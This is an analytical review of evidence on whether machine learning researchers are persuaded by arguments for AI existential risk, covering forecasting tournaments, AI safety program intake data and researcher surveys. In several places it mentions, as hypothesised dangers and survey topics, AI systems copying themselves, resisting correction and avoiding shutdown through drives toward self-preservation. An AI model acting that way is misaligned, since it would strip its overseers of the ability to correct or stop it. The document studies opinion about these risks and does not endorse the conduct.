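Longer exposure to the arguments might have more effect than a short encounter. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried this between June and October 2022 with 89 experts on various global risks and 80 "superforecasters", most of whom had a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two ahead. Participants estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, wrote out their reasons, and tried to persuade each other, with prize money for doing it well.

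Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. Their forecasts differed most on AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. Karger and colleagues suggest that people were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will learn the right answer for decades.

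The format may also have been at fault. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

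The institute dealt with many of these problems in a smaller project in April and May 2023, which it describes in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking, partly by video call. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

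The skeptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so ignorance of them can't explain most of the remaining disagreement. The skeptics tended to distrust long chains of theoretical reasoning about the future, but they expected to change their minds if they saw dangerous abilities in real systems, such as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

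Refusing to change one's mind can be good judgment or stubbornness. Early results don't show whether the experts or the superforecasters are right about 2100, but some count against the superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated progress on three tests of language models, and that superforecasters did so by more. On one mathematics test, the experts had given the actual result a 21 percent chance and the superforecasters 9 percent. But *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well across all 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

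These projects are poor guides to how a typical machine learning researcher would respond. Few of the skeptics were AI experts, and 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a major concern. Most of the experts already had views on these subjects, so the organizers were testing whether argument can move people with settled opinions. A researcher who has never thought about why an AI system might avoid shutdown might respond differently.

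### Conversation compared with reading

A conversation will probably change more minds than a page of text, because an interviewer can hear an objection and answer it, while a writer has to guess which objections readers will raise. When the neuroscientist in the 2022 interviews misunderstood the alignment argument, Gates noticed and explained it again. A reader with the same misunderstanding would have read on with no one to correct them. Gates's interviews were also at least eight times as long as Field's reading task.

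The transcripts contain some signs that people changed their views as they talked. Nine interviewees said both that advanced AI would never arrive and that it would. Gates's team checked four of these cases, and in each one the person estimated a date after first saying it would never arrive. However, some of the nine may have been answering a hypothetical question after Gates pressed them, and four of the nine named a date more than 200 years away.

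Gates's 51 percent and Field's faint shifts measure different things, so they don't show that conversation changes minds while reading does not. Gates asked people to judge whether an interview had affected them in any way, and Field compared people's ratings of particular statements before and after reading. Many of Field's readers might also have said yes to Gates's question, and many of Gates's interviewees might have rated Field's statements the same before and after their interviews.

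Participants in the 2023 project had weeks of discussion, including live calls, and barely converged, which is a reason not to expect too much from conversation. But they started much further apart, and with firmer opinions, than most researchers who are new to the subject. Testing whether conversation has more effect on newcomers would require randomly assigning machine learning researchers to a conversation, a text that takes as long to read, or neither. Months later, someone who took no part in the persuading would have to ask all of them the same questions.

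## Application and intake data from AI safety programs

Organizations that teach AI safety or recruit people to work on it deal with thousands of people a year, and several ask newcomers what they have already done in the field. Their records could add to the limited evidence on how researchers first encounter the core case for AI risk. But the organizations collect this information mainly to choose participants and show results to funders, and they publish little about what people knew when they arrived. The most useful figure comes from Arkose, a nonprofit that Gates founded after the 2022 interviews to hold similar conversations. Of the machine learning researchers Arkose reached by unsolicited email, 46 percent had no prior knowledge of AI safety.

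### What the programs ask

The longest-running course began as AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online seminar that the local effective altruism group EA Cambridge ran in 2021. The organizers asked applicants open questions, such as what they would like to learn. Some applicants wrote at length and others wrote one sentence, which made the applicants hard to compare. The organizers still ranked people by their estimated knowledge of AI safety, machine learning expertise and career level, to put similar people in the same discussion group. They did not publish the rankings.

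The course later moved to a new organization. Applicants in 2022 supplied a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their AI safety experience and career plans, according to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*.

MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 people with research mentors, asked more detailed questions for its summer 2026 program. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, applicants ranked a set of AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. Applicants also ticked the kinds of AI safety activity they had done, such as courses and research programs, and wrote how long they had been involved.

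None of these answers shows whether an applicant knows the main argument for AI risk. A researcher who had read Bostrom closely and rejected his reasoning might rank the risks differently from MATS and get the same low score as someone who had never heard of alignment.

| Program | People | Machine learning experience | New to the arguments | Result at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Cambridge, 2021 | 168 participants | Not given | Not given; readings rated 6.9 out of 10 for novelty | 42% of 83 respondents more concerned about AI |
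| BlueDot Impact, 2022 | 342 accepted from 450 applicants | Not given | Not given; 5% already worked on AI safety | 36% working on AI safety by 2024 |
| Arkose, 2023–2025 | 311 people called | All | 46% of those reached by unsolicited email | 78% of those who gave feedback said the call sped up their involvement |
| ARENA, autumn 2025 | 27 participants, about 280 applicants | Average self-rating on neural networks: 6.8 out of 10 | Few, by design | Confidence that AI safety was the right field rose from 7.7 to 8.4 out of 10 |
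| ARENA, early 2026 | 29 participants, about 370 applicants | Average self-rating on neural networks: 6.2 out of 10 | Few, by design | The same measure rose from 8.3 to 8.7 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 2,200 applicants | Not given | Not given | None yet |

The closest measure of research background that MATS publishes is applicants' education. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that 20 percent of applicants were at doctoral level in the sixth cohort, 28 percent in the ninth and 8 percent in the tenth, which is the cohort in the table. The 8 percent figure is probably a data error, since the percentages for that cohort add up to only 75.

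Other published numbers are about program size. More than 10,000 people have taken BlueDot Impact's courses, but that figure doesn't show what they knew beforehand. SPAR, a part-time remote research program, accepted about 300 people in one recent round, and ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, gets 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places. Neither appears to have published how familiar its applicants were with the arguments.

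### Researchers who answered an unsolicited email

Arkose wrote to between 200 and 500 machine learning professionals a week, and 2.3 percent responded. Its staff held calls averaging 37 minutes, in which they introduced catastrophic risks from AI and then discussed research, jobs and funding that might suit the person. By June 2025, when Arkose closed for lack of money, 179 of its calls had come from emails to researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

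The month before, Arkose reported that 46 percent of such people had no prior knowledge of the subject and 25 percent had heard vague arguments but were largely unfamiliar with it. That leaves 29 percent who knew more.

Arkose's higher figure does not necessarily mean that awareness had fallen since 2022, when 24 percent of Gates's interviewees had never heard of AI safety. Someone who had heard the term could still seem to Arkose's staff to know nothing about the subject. The staff made that judgment after each call and published no criteria for it.

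The two groups of researchers also differed. In an earlier funding appeal, Arkose said it focused on people with little experience with AI safety, because a call could make the most difference to them. That would raise the share of newcomers. It had also ranked its contacts by how likely they seemed to be interested, which could lower that share if people whose work already touched on safety came near the top.

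As the staff worked down this ranking, the response rate dropped from 2.9 to 1.7 percent, as would be expected if less interested people reply less often. But a new director took over the calls at about the same time, and her British working hours made it harder for American researchers to book one.

About 41 percent of the 311 professionals are known to have said that the call accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Arkose gave the figure as 78 percent in its closing announcement, but according to a footnote only 52 percent gave feedback, and the 78 percent is a share of those who did. In a breakdown of 86 earlier replies, Arkose found that 62 percent reported a gain of up to three months and 3.5 percent a significant change of direction.

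Newcomers would find this question hard to answer, because a professor who first heard of the alignment problem half an hour ago can hardly know when they would otherwise have started working on it. Later behavior is better evidence, but there is little of it. Of the first 12 people to answer Arkose's six-month questionnaire, five said they had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three said they had done research they would not otherwise have done.

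### Courses lasting several weeks

Participants in the 2021 seminar spent seven weeks on the subject, with about two hours of reading and a 90-minute discussion each week. EA Cambridge reports that of the 83 who returned the feedback form, 42 percent had become more concerned about AI risk, 49 percent had not changed, 5 percent had become less concerned and 4 percent were unsure. Some of those who became more concerned said they now understood more ways things could go wrong, or saw few concrete paths to safety. Those who became less concerned had come to appreciate how much researchers disagree.

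Half the participants did not return the form, and those who did were recalling their earlier views. The organizers relied on memory for the career question because they thought applicants might exaggerate their interest to get in. On average, respondents put their earlier chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 57.5 percent and their current chance at 68 percent.

People who start at 57.5 percent are not typical machine learning researchers. But they rated the readings 6.9 out of 10 for novelty, which suggests that many were seriously considering a career in the field before they had read much of its standard literature.

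BlueDot Impact tracked how many of the 342 people it accepted to its course in 2022 went on to work on AI safety. It estimated that 18 were already doing so when they were accepted. In January 2024, it searched their online profiles and surveyed them, and found that 123 were working on AI safety more or less full time. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had not expressed this interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

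Those 20 are the people the course is most likely to have persuaded, but BlueDot does not say how many of the 342 started out uninterested, so there is no way to calculate a success rate. BlueDot also had no comparison group. The 108 applicants it rejected would have made an imperfect one, since their careers would give some idea of how many people entered the field without the course.

The newest reports measure skills and careers. ARENA, a course in London of up to five weeks, teaches the engineering side of AI safety. In early 2026, its participants' average self-rating in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, rose from 3.7 to 7.0 out of 10. At the end of the previous round, ARENA also asked participants about their skills and career plans. A participant could improve on all these measures without examining the argument that AI systems will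 resist correction. In 2025 MATS surveyed 123 former fellows about their jobs, papers and funding, and warned that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

### Which traits predicted engagement

Recruiters would like to predict which researchers will take an interest in AI safety. Gates looked for clues in the 97 interviews and in charts of the 2022 AI Impacts survey from *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, but found few useful ones.

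The interviews and the survey often gave different results. In the interviews, age made little difference, and those who rejected the arguments were, if anything, a couple of years younger. In the survey, people early in their careers were more concerned than their seniors. Academics and industry researchers accepted the arguments about equally often in the interviews, but Gates read the survey charts as showing more worry in industry. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* summarizes the same data differently, reporting that academics were more worried about existential risk overall, while industry researchers were more worried about humans losing control of AI.

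Gates tentatively planned to approach more researchers in reinforcement learning and statistical inference and fewer in computer vision and optimization, but warned that the results by field "were chaotic and should not be trusted". Of the background traits, the ranking of an interviewee's university best predicted who accepted the arguments, but it accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation.

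A lasting effect was even harder to predict. Neither interviewees' expectations about advanced AI nor their opinion of the arguments reliably predicted one. Those who thought advanced AI would never arrive were less likely to report a change of mind, but the correlation was 0.24 among 57 people, which could be due to chance.

Interviewees' willingness to work on alignment seemed to depend on practical matters. Gates suspected that many took the question to mean whether they were free to add a project close to their existing research. Gates therefore advised recruiters to offer researchers specific problems related to their own work instead of general philosophical ideas. Interviewees who expected advanced AI sooner were also more interested.

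MATS had a far larger sample but used a different outcome, which was whether at least one mentor put an applicant on a ranked list of candidates. For each predictor, its analysts calculated how often a randomly chosen ranked applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unranked one. Chance would give 50 percent. The figure was 65 percent for the score for ordering AI risks, 60 percent for years of involvement, and 53 percent for the number of kinds of AI safety activity.

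Among the fifth of applicants with the highest risk-ordering scores, 15 percent got onto a mentor's list, compared with 4 percent of the lowest fifth. Mentors also care about research skill, so their choices are a poor guide to how interested an applicant was. Applications were also only moderately informative about later performance. MATS (2026) found that they explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts.

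### How people first meet the arguments

Published counts of where participants first came across the core case for AI risk are hard to find, though intake forms are a natural place to ask. EA Cambridge lists the usual sources as *Superintelligence* and other books, effective altruism, the LessWrong forum, friends, blogs, and Rob Miles's YouTube videos about AI safety, but does not say how many participants first heard the case from each.

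AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, ran a survey in early 2021. A former staff member of the organization, commenting on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, estimated from the timing of the replies that roughly half the respondents came from Miles's audience. This estimate covers only how they heard about the survey, and some may have met the arguments elsewhere years earlier.

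MATS tried to record which courses and programs its 2026 applicants had taken, which would have shown at least part of their route into AI safety. A fault in the form showed the questions about courses to people who ticked "research program", and the questions about research programs to people who ticked the option for courses. The detailed answers are therefore unreliable for everyone who did not tick both.

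Even a complete count would partly reflect where the programs advertise. ARENA uses narrow channels, such as AI safety discussion groups and the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, to reach people who already know something about the subject. Among the people Arkose spoke with on its calls, those who came through referrals or applied on their own were generally more familiar with AI safety than those who answered an email.

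The records are more informative about what interested people lack. After seven weeks, participants in the 2021 seminar were often still confused about the difference between outer alignment (rewarding a system for the right thing) and inner alignment (getting it to adopt the goal it was rewarded for). They also wanted more concrete project ideas and material to send to experienced machine learning researchers. Academics in AI Safety Support's survey asked for overviews, reading lists and research problems, while people in industry were more interested in jobs and internships. The former staff member recalled that somewhere between 20 and 70 percent of respondents didn't know that the help they wanted already existed.

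### From applicants to the whole field

None of these figures can be used to estimate how many machine learning researchers know the core risk case, because knowing it affects who applies. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 researchers know the argument, and that 10 percent of them apply to a program, compared with 2 percent of the other 800. The program then receives 20 applications from people who know the argument and 16 from people who don't. Those who know it make up 56 percent of the applicants but only 20 percent of the field.

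Admissions can widen the gap. BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* states that the organization rejects more than half of applications to that course. If a program in the example accepted informed applicants at twice the rate of others, 71 percent of its participants would be informed.

Working backward requires knowing how much more likely informed people are to apply. If *s* is their share of applicants and *r* is how many times as likely they are to apply, their share of the field is

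*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

With *s* at 56 percent, the answer is 56 percent if *r* is 1, 20 percent if *r* is 5, and 11 percent if *r* is 10. No program appears to have measured *r*, which would require surveying people who never applied.

Arkose's email campaign partly avoided this problem by approaching researchers who had not come forward, but they still chose whether to reply. About 54 percent of those who took a call had at least a vague knowledge of AI safety. If researchers with that knowledge were twice as likely as others to end up on a call, their share among all the researchers Arkose could have emailed would be 37 percent. If they were half as likely, perhaps because Arkose was looking for newcomers, it would be 70 percent.

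## Whether researchers who know the arguments worry more

People who know the core arguments for AI risk are more likely than others to join AI safety programs, but they may have been worried before they learned the arguments. Field suggests that knowing the arguments affects how much researchers across the profession worry, and that doubt about AI risk may stem "more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement with its premises". If that is right, explaining the arguments should remove much of the doubt.

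In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55 percent of 671 researchers attributed people's concerns about AI risk largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the result in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

Five studies have compared people's knowledge of the subject, or something close to it, with how concerned they are. In most of them, people who knew more were also more concerned, but the differences were usually small, and several could be due to chance.

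| Study | Measure of knowledge | Measure of concern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Familiarity with instrumental convergence | Agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated | Correlation of −0.23 |
| Field | Familiarity with scalable oversight | Agreeing that people can always turn AIs off | 15% of those familiar, 41% of others |
| Field | Familiarity with instrumental convergence | Agreeing that future AIs will be tools without goals | 29% of those familiar, 41% of others |
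| Zhang and colleagues | Familiarity with AI safety research | Wanting it to have a higher priority | 0.10 points higher per step of familiarity |
| Gates's interviews | Having heard of AI alignment | Calling the alignment argument valid | About 64% of those who had, 53% of others |
| Grace and colleagues | Amount of earlier thought about the subject | Median probability of extinction or disempowerment | 9% with more thought, 5% with less |
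| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Earlier exposure to the arguments | Probability of extinction or disempowerment, before the talk | No significant correlation |

### The correlations behind the claim

The correlation of −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1, means that people who knew instrumental convergence better were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated. The two answers share about 5 percent of their variation (the square of the correlation). With 111 respondents, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05, which excludes zero. Field's conclusion describes unfamiliarity and low concern as strongly correlated, but this relationship is weak.

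The gap over the off switch is wider. The percentages are consistent with 4 of the 26 people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and 35 of the 85 others. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The 12-point gap over tools without goals could easily be due to chance, since only about 23 people knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well.

Field also had 20 pairs of answers to choose from, because each of the four safety terms can be paired with each of the five beliefs that the paper treats as most important. The text discusses three of these pairs. Even if knowledge and belief were unrelated, about one pair in 20 would pass the usual test of statistical significance.

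Familiarity with the term "scalable oversight" is an odd predictor of views about the off switch, since someone could know the methods without having considered why a system might resist shutdown. If people change their minds because they follow the reasoning, knowledge of instrumental convergence should be a better predictor. Knowing about scalable oversight may just be a sign that someone is involved in AI safety.

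These percentages allow a rough test of the claim that doubt comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Suppose unfamiliarity causes the whole difference between the groups. If everyone were familiar with scalable oversight, agreement about the off switch would fall from 35 to 15 percent, so unfamiliarity would account for 57 percent of that agreement. The same calculation for tools without goals gives a fall from 37 to 29 percent, or about a fifth. Even on this assumption, which favors the claim, only one of the two comparisons supports it.

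### The effect of seven safety researchers

Much of this evidence depends on very few people. The sample apparently included seven safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship. None of them agreed with the off-switch statement, which would have meant rating it 4 or 5. Their average was 1.29 out of 5, so their ratings must add up to 9, and a single 4 would have made the total at least 10 even if the other six had all chosen 1.

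If all seven knew scalable oversight well, then 4 of the other 19 people who knew it agreed with the statement, or 21 percent. The gap would shrink from 26 points to 20, and a gap of 20 points would occur by chance about one time in ten. Unfamiliarity would account for at most 44 percent of the agreement.

The seven safety researchers may have had an even larger effect on the correlation of −0.23. Field does not report the correlation without them, but it can be estimated roughly from the published figures. If they averaged 3.5 for familiarity with instrumental convergence, on a scale from 0 to 4, the correlation among the other 104 respondents would be about −0.10. It would be about −0.14 if they averaged 3, and −0.07 if they averaged 4. None of these is distinguishable from zero in a group of that size.

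Safety researchers know the arguments, and most of them worry. But they chose to work on the problem, so their answers are poor evidence of how an ordinary researcher would respond to learning the same arguments.

The most concerned respondents to the survey knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. By the same reasoning, a skeptic could conclude that worry comes from ignorance of how AI works. The safety researchers may also explain this result, since they were less familiar with topics such as Markov random fields.

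### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field sees two worldviews in the answers. People who regard AI as a "controllable tool" tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner and know fewer AI safety terms. People who regard AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect AIs to have drives toward self-preservation and control, and think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. They are more likely to work on safety and less likely to be engineers.

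Field identified these worldviews from correlations between answers, linking two beliefs in a diagram if their correlation was at least 0.25. These correlations are evidence that certain opinions go together, but not that researchers divide into two camps. The same correlations would appear if researchers ranged from relaxed to worried, with most near the middle. At least a fifth of respondents held a central belief from each worldview, agreeing both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned.

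The wording of the statements may exaggerate the division. Agreeing with any of the three "tool" statements expresses reassurance, while agreeing with either of the two "agent" statements expresses worry. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Their answers strengthen the correlations within each set and weaken the opposition between the sets, which can make a single range of opinion look like two clusters. This can't be the whole explanation, because views on whether AIs might have welfare hardly correlated with the other beliefs.

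If the two worldviews are real, they are evidence against the idea that doubt comes mainly from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool is likely to reject the first of Carlsmith's six claims, that people will be able to build powerful AI agents, whether or not they know the term "instrumental convergence". Field partly accepts this, concluding that some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what AI is.

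Field also borrows Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineers, who tend to start from problems in existing systems, and people with a more philosophical approach, who are willing to reason about very advanced systems that do not exist yet. Someone who likes that second kind of reasoning could be drawn to read about instrumental convergence and also be more easily convinced by it, in which case knowledge and worry would be correlated without either causing the other.

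### Evidence from larger surveys

In 2019, 284 people told Zhang and colleagues both how familiar they were with AI safety research and how much priority it should have. Zhang and colleagues used regression, which estimates how much one answer changes on average when another rises by one point. Familiarity was scored from 0 to 4, and priority from −2 ("much less" than today) to 2 ("much more").

| Model | Change in priority per point of familiarity | Standard error | 95% range |
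|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity alone | 0.100 | 0.049 | 0.004 to 0.196 |
| With gender, place of first degree, place of work and type of workplace | 0.086 | 0.047 | −0.006 to 0.178 |

The estimate from the simpler model was just distinguishable from zero before correction for multiple tests, and the other estimate was not. Zhang and colleagues made this correction because running many tests will produce some positive results by chance. After it, neither estimate was statistically significant.

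Even if the first estimate were exactly right, the link would be small, with the most familiar respondents scoring 0.4 points higher than the least familiar. Someone with no familiarity would still score about 0.7, which is closer to "more" than to "about the same". Gender made a larger difference: men scored 0.48 points lower than women and people of other genders, with the other characteristics held constant, and that result did hold after the correction.

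The question about priority could hide some of the effect of knowledge on worry, because respondents had to compare the priority they wanted for safety with its present level. Someone who knows the safety field well may be very worried and still think the field already gets enough attention. Familiarity did predict support for pre-publication review, in which research institutions discuss a paper's ethical implications before releasing it. But people can want such reviews because they fear misuse, without believing that AI systems will resist correction.

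Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, not what they knew. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 9 percent among those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5 percent among those who answered "a little" or "very little". The median varied about as much with where respondents had taken their first degree, at 10 percent for Asia and 5 percent for both Europe and North America.

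Another comparison in the same paper shows a larger gap but probably contains a misprint. In one table, 71 percent of the people who had thought more, and 34 percent of those who had thought less, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent. The median for the people who had thought more should then also be above 10 percent, but the next table gives it as 5 percent. The figures for extremely good outcomes are inconsistent in the other direction. Only 41 percent of the people who had thought more put the chance above 10 percent, so their median should be 10 percent or lower, but it is given as 15 percent.

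Swapping the 71 and the 41 resolves both conflicts. The shares for extremely bad outcomes would then be 41 and 34 percent, which also fits the 38 percent for the whole sample. If so, people who had thought more about the subject were only a little more likely to see a serious chance of catastrophe.

They also gave extremely good outcomes a higher median probability, 15 percent compared with 10 percent among those who had thought less. Grace and colleagues warn that the direction of causation is unclear, since concern about advanced AI may lead people to think about it a great deal.

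### Doubt among people who have heard the argument

Gates's interviews test more directly whether unfamiliarity explains doubt, because Gates explained the alignment argument before asking people to judge it. About 25 of the 39 people who had already heard of AI alignment called the argument valid at some point, compared with 30 of the 57 who had not. The difference could be due to chance, and the five recommended researchers may also explain some of it. If all five had heard of alignment and accepted the argument, the share who accepted it among the other 34 who had heard of alignment would be 59 percent, 6 points above the share among those who had not.

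Gates explained the argument, but 40 of the 95 people who responded never called it valid. If doubt came mainly from not having heard the argument, the explanation should have removed most of it. Some of the 40 may have misunderstood the short explanation and might have agreed after a longer one, but the others disagreed with an argument they had just heard.

Many researchers also worry without knowing the terms. Field cites the 77 percent who wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe as a sign that few respondents rejected the premises. But 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, so at least 40 percent of respondents wanted researchers to be concerned while knowing the term at most by name. Knowing the arguments doesn't guarantee worry either. In the forecasting project of 2023, the skeptics could summarize the case for concern well and still put the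 risk at about one in a thousand.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* does not support a simple link between exposure and worry either. In its Harvard audience, earlier exposure did not predict estimates before the talk, and the correlation that appeared afterward was negative (−0.25).

The result from before the talk is weak evidence, because a sample of 89 would miss a true correlation of 0.23 about four times in ten. Self-selection could also have hidden a link. People who knew little about the arguments and weren't worried had little reason to attend an evening talk on them. If they stayed away, the less informed people in the audience would have been more worried than less informed people in general.

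### Why knowledge and worry might go together

If researchers who know the arguments worry more, the simplest explanation is that the arguments persuade people. In that case, people should become more worried after learning the arguments, even if they did not choose to learn them. A university course that requires every student to read the arguments would be a good place to test this, particularly if the university randomly assigned students to take it in the autumn or the spring. At the end of the autumn, the students who had taken the course should be more worried than those still waiting to take it.

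Alternatively, people may worry first and read the arguments afterward. A researcher alarmed by a new model's abilities might look for an explanation and come across Bostrom's work. In that case, worried researchers would be more likely to read the arguments later, and students who were assigned them would become no more worried than students who weren't.

Disagreement can also cause unfamiliarity. Someone who hears about the coffee-fetching robot over lunch and finds the story silly has no reason to learn that philosophers call the idea instrumental convergence. This person would later count as unfamiliar with the idea in a survey, and an analyst might attribute their doubt to ignorance. If this happens often, concern should correlate more strongly with knowing the terms than with having heard the reasoning in plain language. A survey could test this by asking about both.

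Safety jobs may also create a link between knowing the arguments and worrying, because they attract people who already accept the arguments and then teach them the vocabulary. If so, the link should be strong in samples that include safety researchers and weak in samples without them. The rough estimate for the 104 other respondents fits this prediction, and Field could test it properly by repeating the analysis without the seven safety researchers.

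*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* attributes the field's inaction mostly to an unspoken assumption that things will go well by default and that nobody needs to change course without overwhelming evidence. On this view, a researcher could know the arguments, find no error in them and carry on as before. That would fit Gates's finding that people who called the alignment argument valid were no more interested in working on the problem than people who did not. But this account is an advocate's impression of other people's thinking, and a skeptic might reply that demanding strong evidence for a forecast of catastrophe is a considered position.

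Surveying the same researchers twice, about a year apart, would help separate these explanations. If learning the arguments makes researchers worry, worry should increase more among those who learned them between surveys than among those who did not. If worried researchers seek the arguments out, those more worried in the first survey should be more likely to have learned them by the second. Zhang and colleagues recommend such studies, and they had already contacted people who took part in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, so tracing researchers after several years is practical.

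Repeated surveys would still leave some doubt, because a widely reported AI accident could make people both read more and worry more. Each survey would also need about 780 respondents, seven times as many as Field had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had more than three times the required number, but it asked how much thought respondents had given to the subject, not whether they had encountered the argument.

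## Open and prompted questions, and who answers the surveys

Two large surveys of AI researchers, less than a year apart, produced results that seem to conflict, mostly because they asked different questions. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and about 3 percent named existential risk. The rest of the conflict depends on who answered, which is harder to settle because most of the people invited to each survey did not take part.

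### The University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues drew their sample from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers. They collected 43,325 AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024, which had 165,226 authors. They emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment.

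People started 7,595 questionnaires and finished 5,318. The team analyzed 4,260, keeping only finished questionnaires from people who had agreed to a consent form. It reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started. The 4,260 people whose answers were analyzed were 4.3 percent of those invited. They worked in 92 countries, and 77 percent were at universities or research organizations.

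The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into trial categories. The team then settled on 51 categories and assigned each answer to as many as three. The table shows the eight most common worries, followed by those closest to the core risk case.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
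| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came 16th, mentioned by about 126 people. But the coders put some closely related answers in other categories. They filed a worry about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment, although AI Impacts treats that outcome as equivalent to extinction. The last five shares in the table add up to 12 percent, but one answer could fall into several categories, so between 4 and 12 percent of people raised at least one of these worries. The team's main coder, writing for the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, acknowledged that the 3 percent figure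 "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason.

### Mentioning a risk and judging one

The UCL team also asked the same people about some subjects directly, and the results show that open answers leave out many concerns people express when asked. Only 3.8 percent of the open answers mentioned inequality, but when asked, a large majority said they worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others. Training data came up in 1.1 percent of the open answers, yet more than 65 percent of respondents wanted some restriction on companies' use of public text and images to train their models. Cybercrime was among the top three harms respondents chose from a list, though security and fraud together came to about 2 percent in the open answers.

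AI Impacts also found researchers more concerned about misinformation than about rogue AI when it asked about degrees of concern. Grace and colleagues gave 1,345 researchers a list of 11 scenarios, and 86 percent said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by the number of people who chose "extreme concern". But for each scenario, including those that few people would mention first, more than 30 percent thought that at least substantial concern was deserved.

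Most researchers also give a probability above zero when asked for the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from AI. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 25 percent put it at zero. In 2023, 58 percent put it at 5 percent or more.

Suppose that everyone in a profession thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to damage elections through misinformation. If a survey asks for their greatest worry, they may all answer "misinformation". If it asks instead for the probability of extinction, the median answer will be 5 percent, even though their views are the same.

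A skeptic could reply that people who really believed the 5 percent figure would mention extinction first, since a 5 percent chance of eight billion people dying amounts to 400 million expected deaths. The objection does suggest that many of the estimates are quick guesses that have little effect on how people think about AI. But the guesses could still be sincere, because people seldom worry in proportion to expected deaths, and they may name a harm because it is happening now or because they could do something about it.

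A respondent who doesn't list a risk as a concern may still know of it. One person, whose answer the UCL coders filed under malicious use, wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and gave the murderous computers from two films as examples. This person had heard of the idea but was more worried about what people would do with less capable systems. Another wrote "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", which counts as existential risk but does not show that the writer knows why a machine would resist being switched off.

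What people mention also depends on whether they expect artificial general intelligence. About half of the UCL respondents agreed that it is inevitable. Of that half, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed.

### Effects of question wording

Small changes to the wording of a prompted question can also change the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. The first asked about extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances in general, and 47 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The second asked only about cases in which humans had failed to control advanced AI. The first version covered these cases and others, so answers to the second should have been lower, but 51 percent gave at least 10 percent. The third version added a limit of 100 years, and 41 percent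 gave at least 10 percent.

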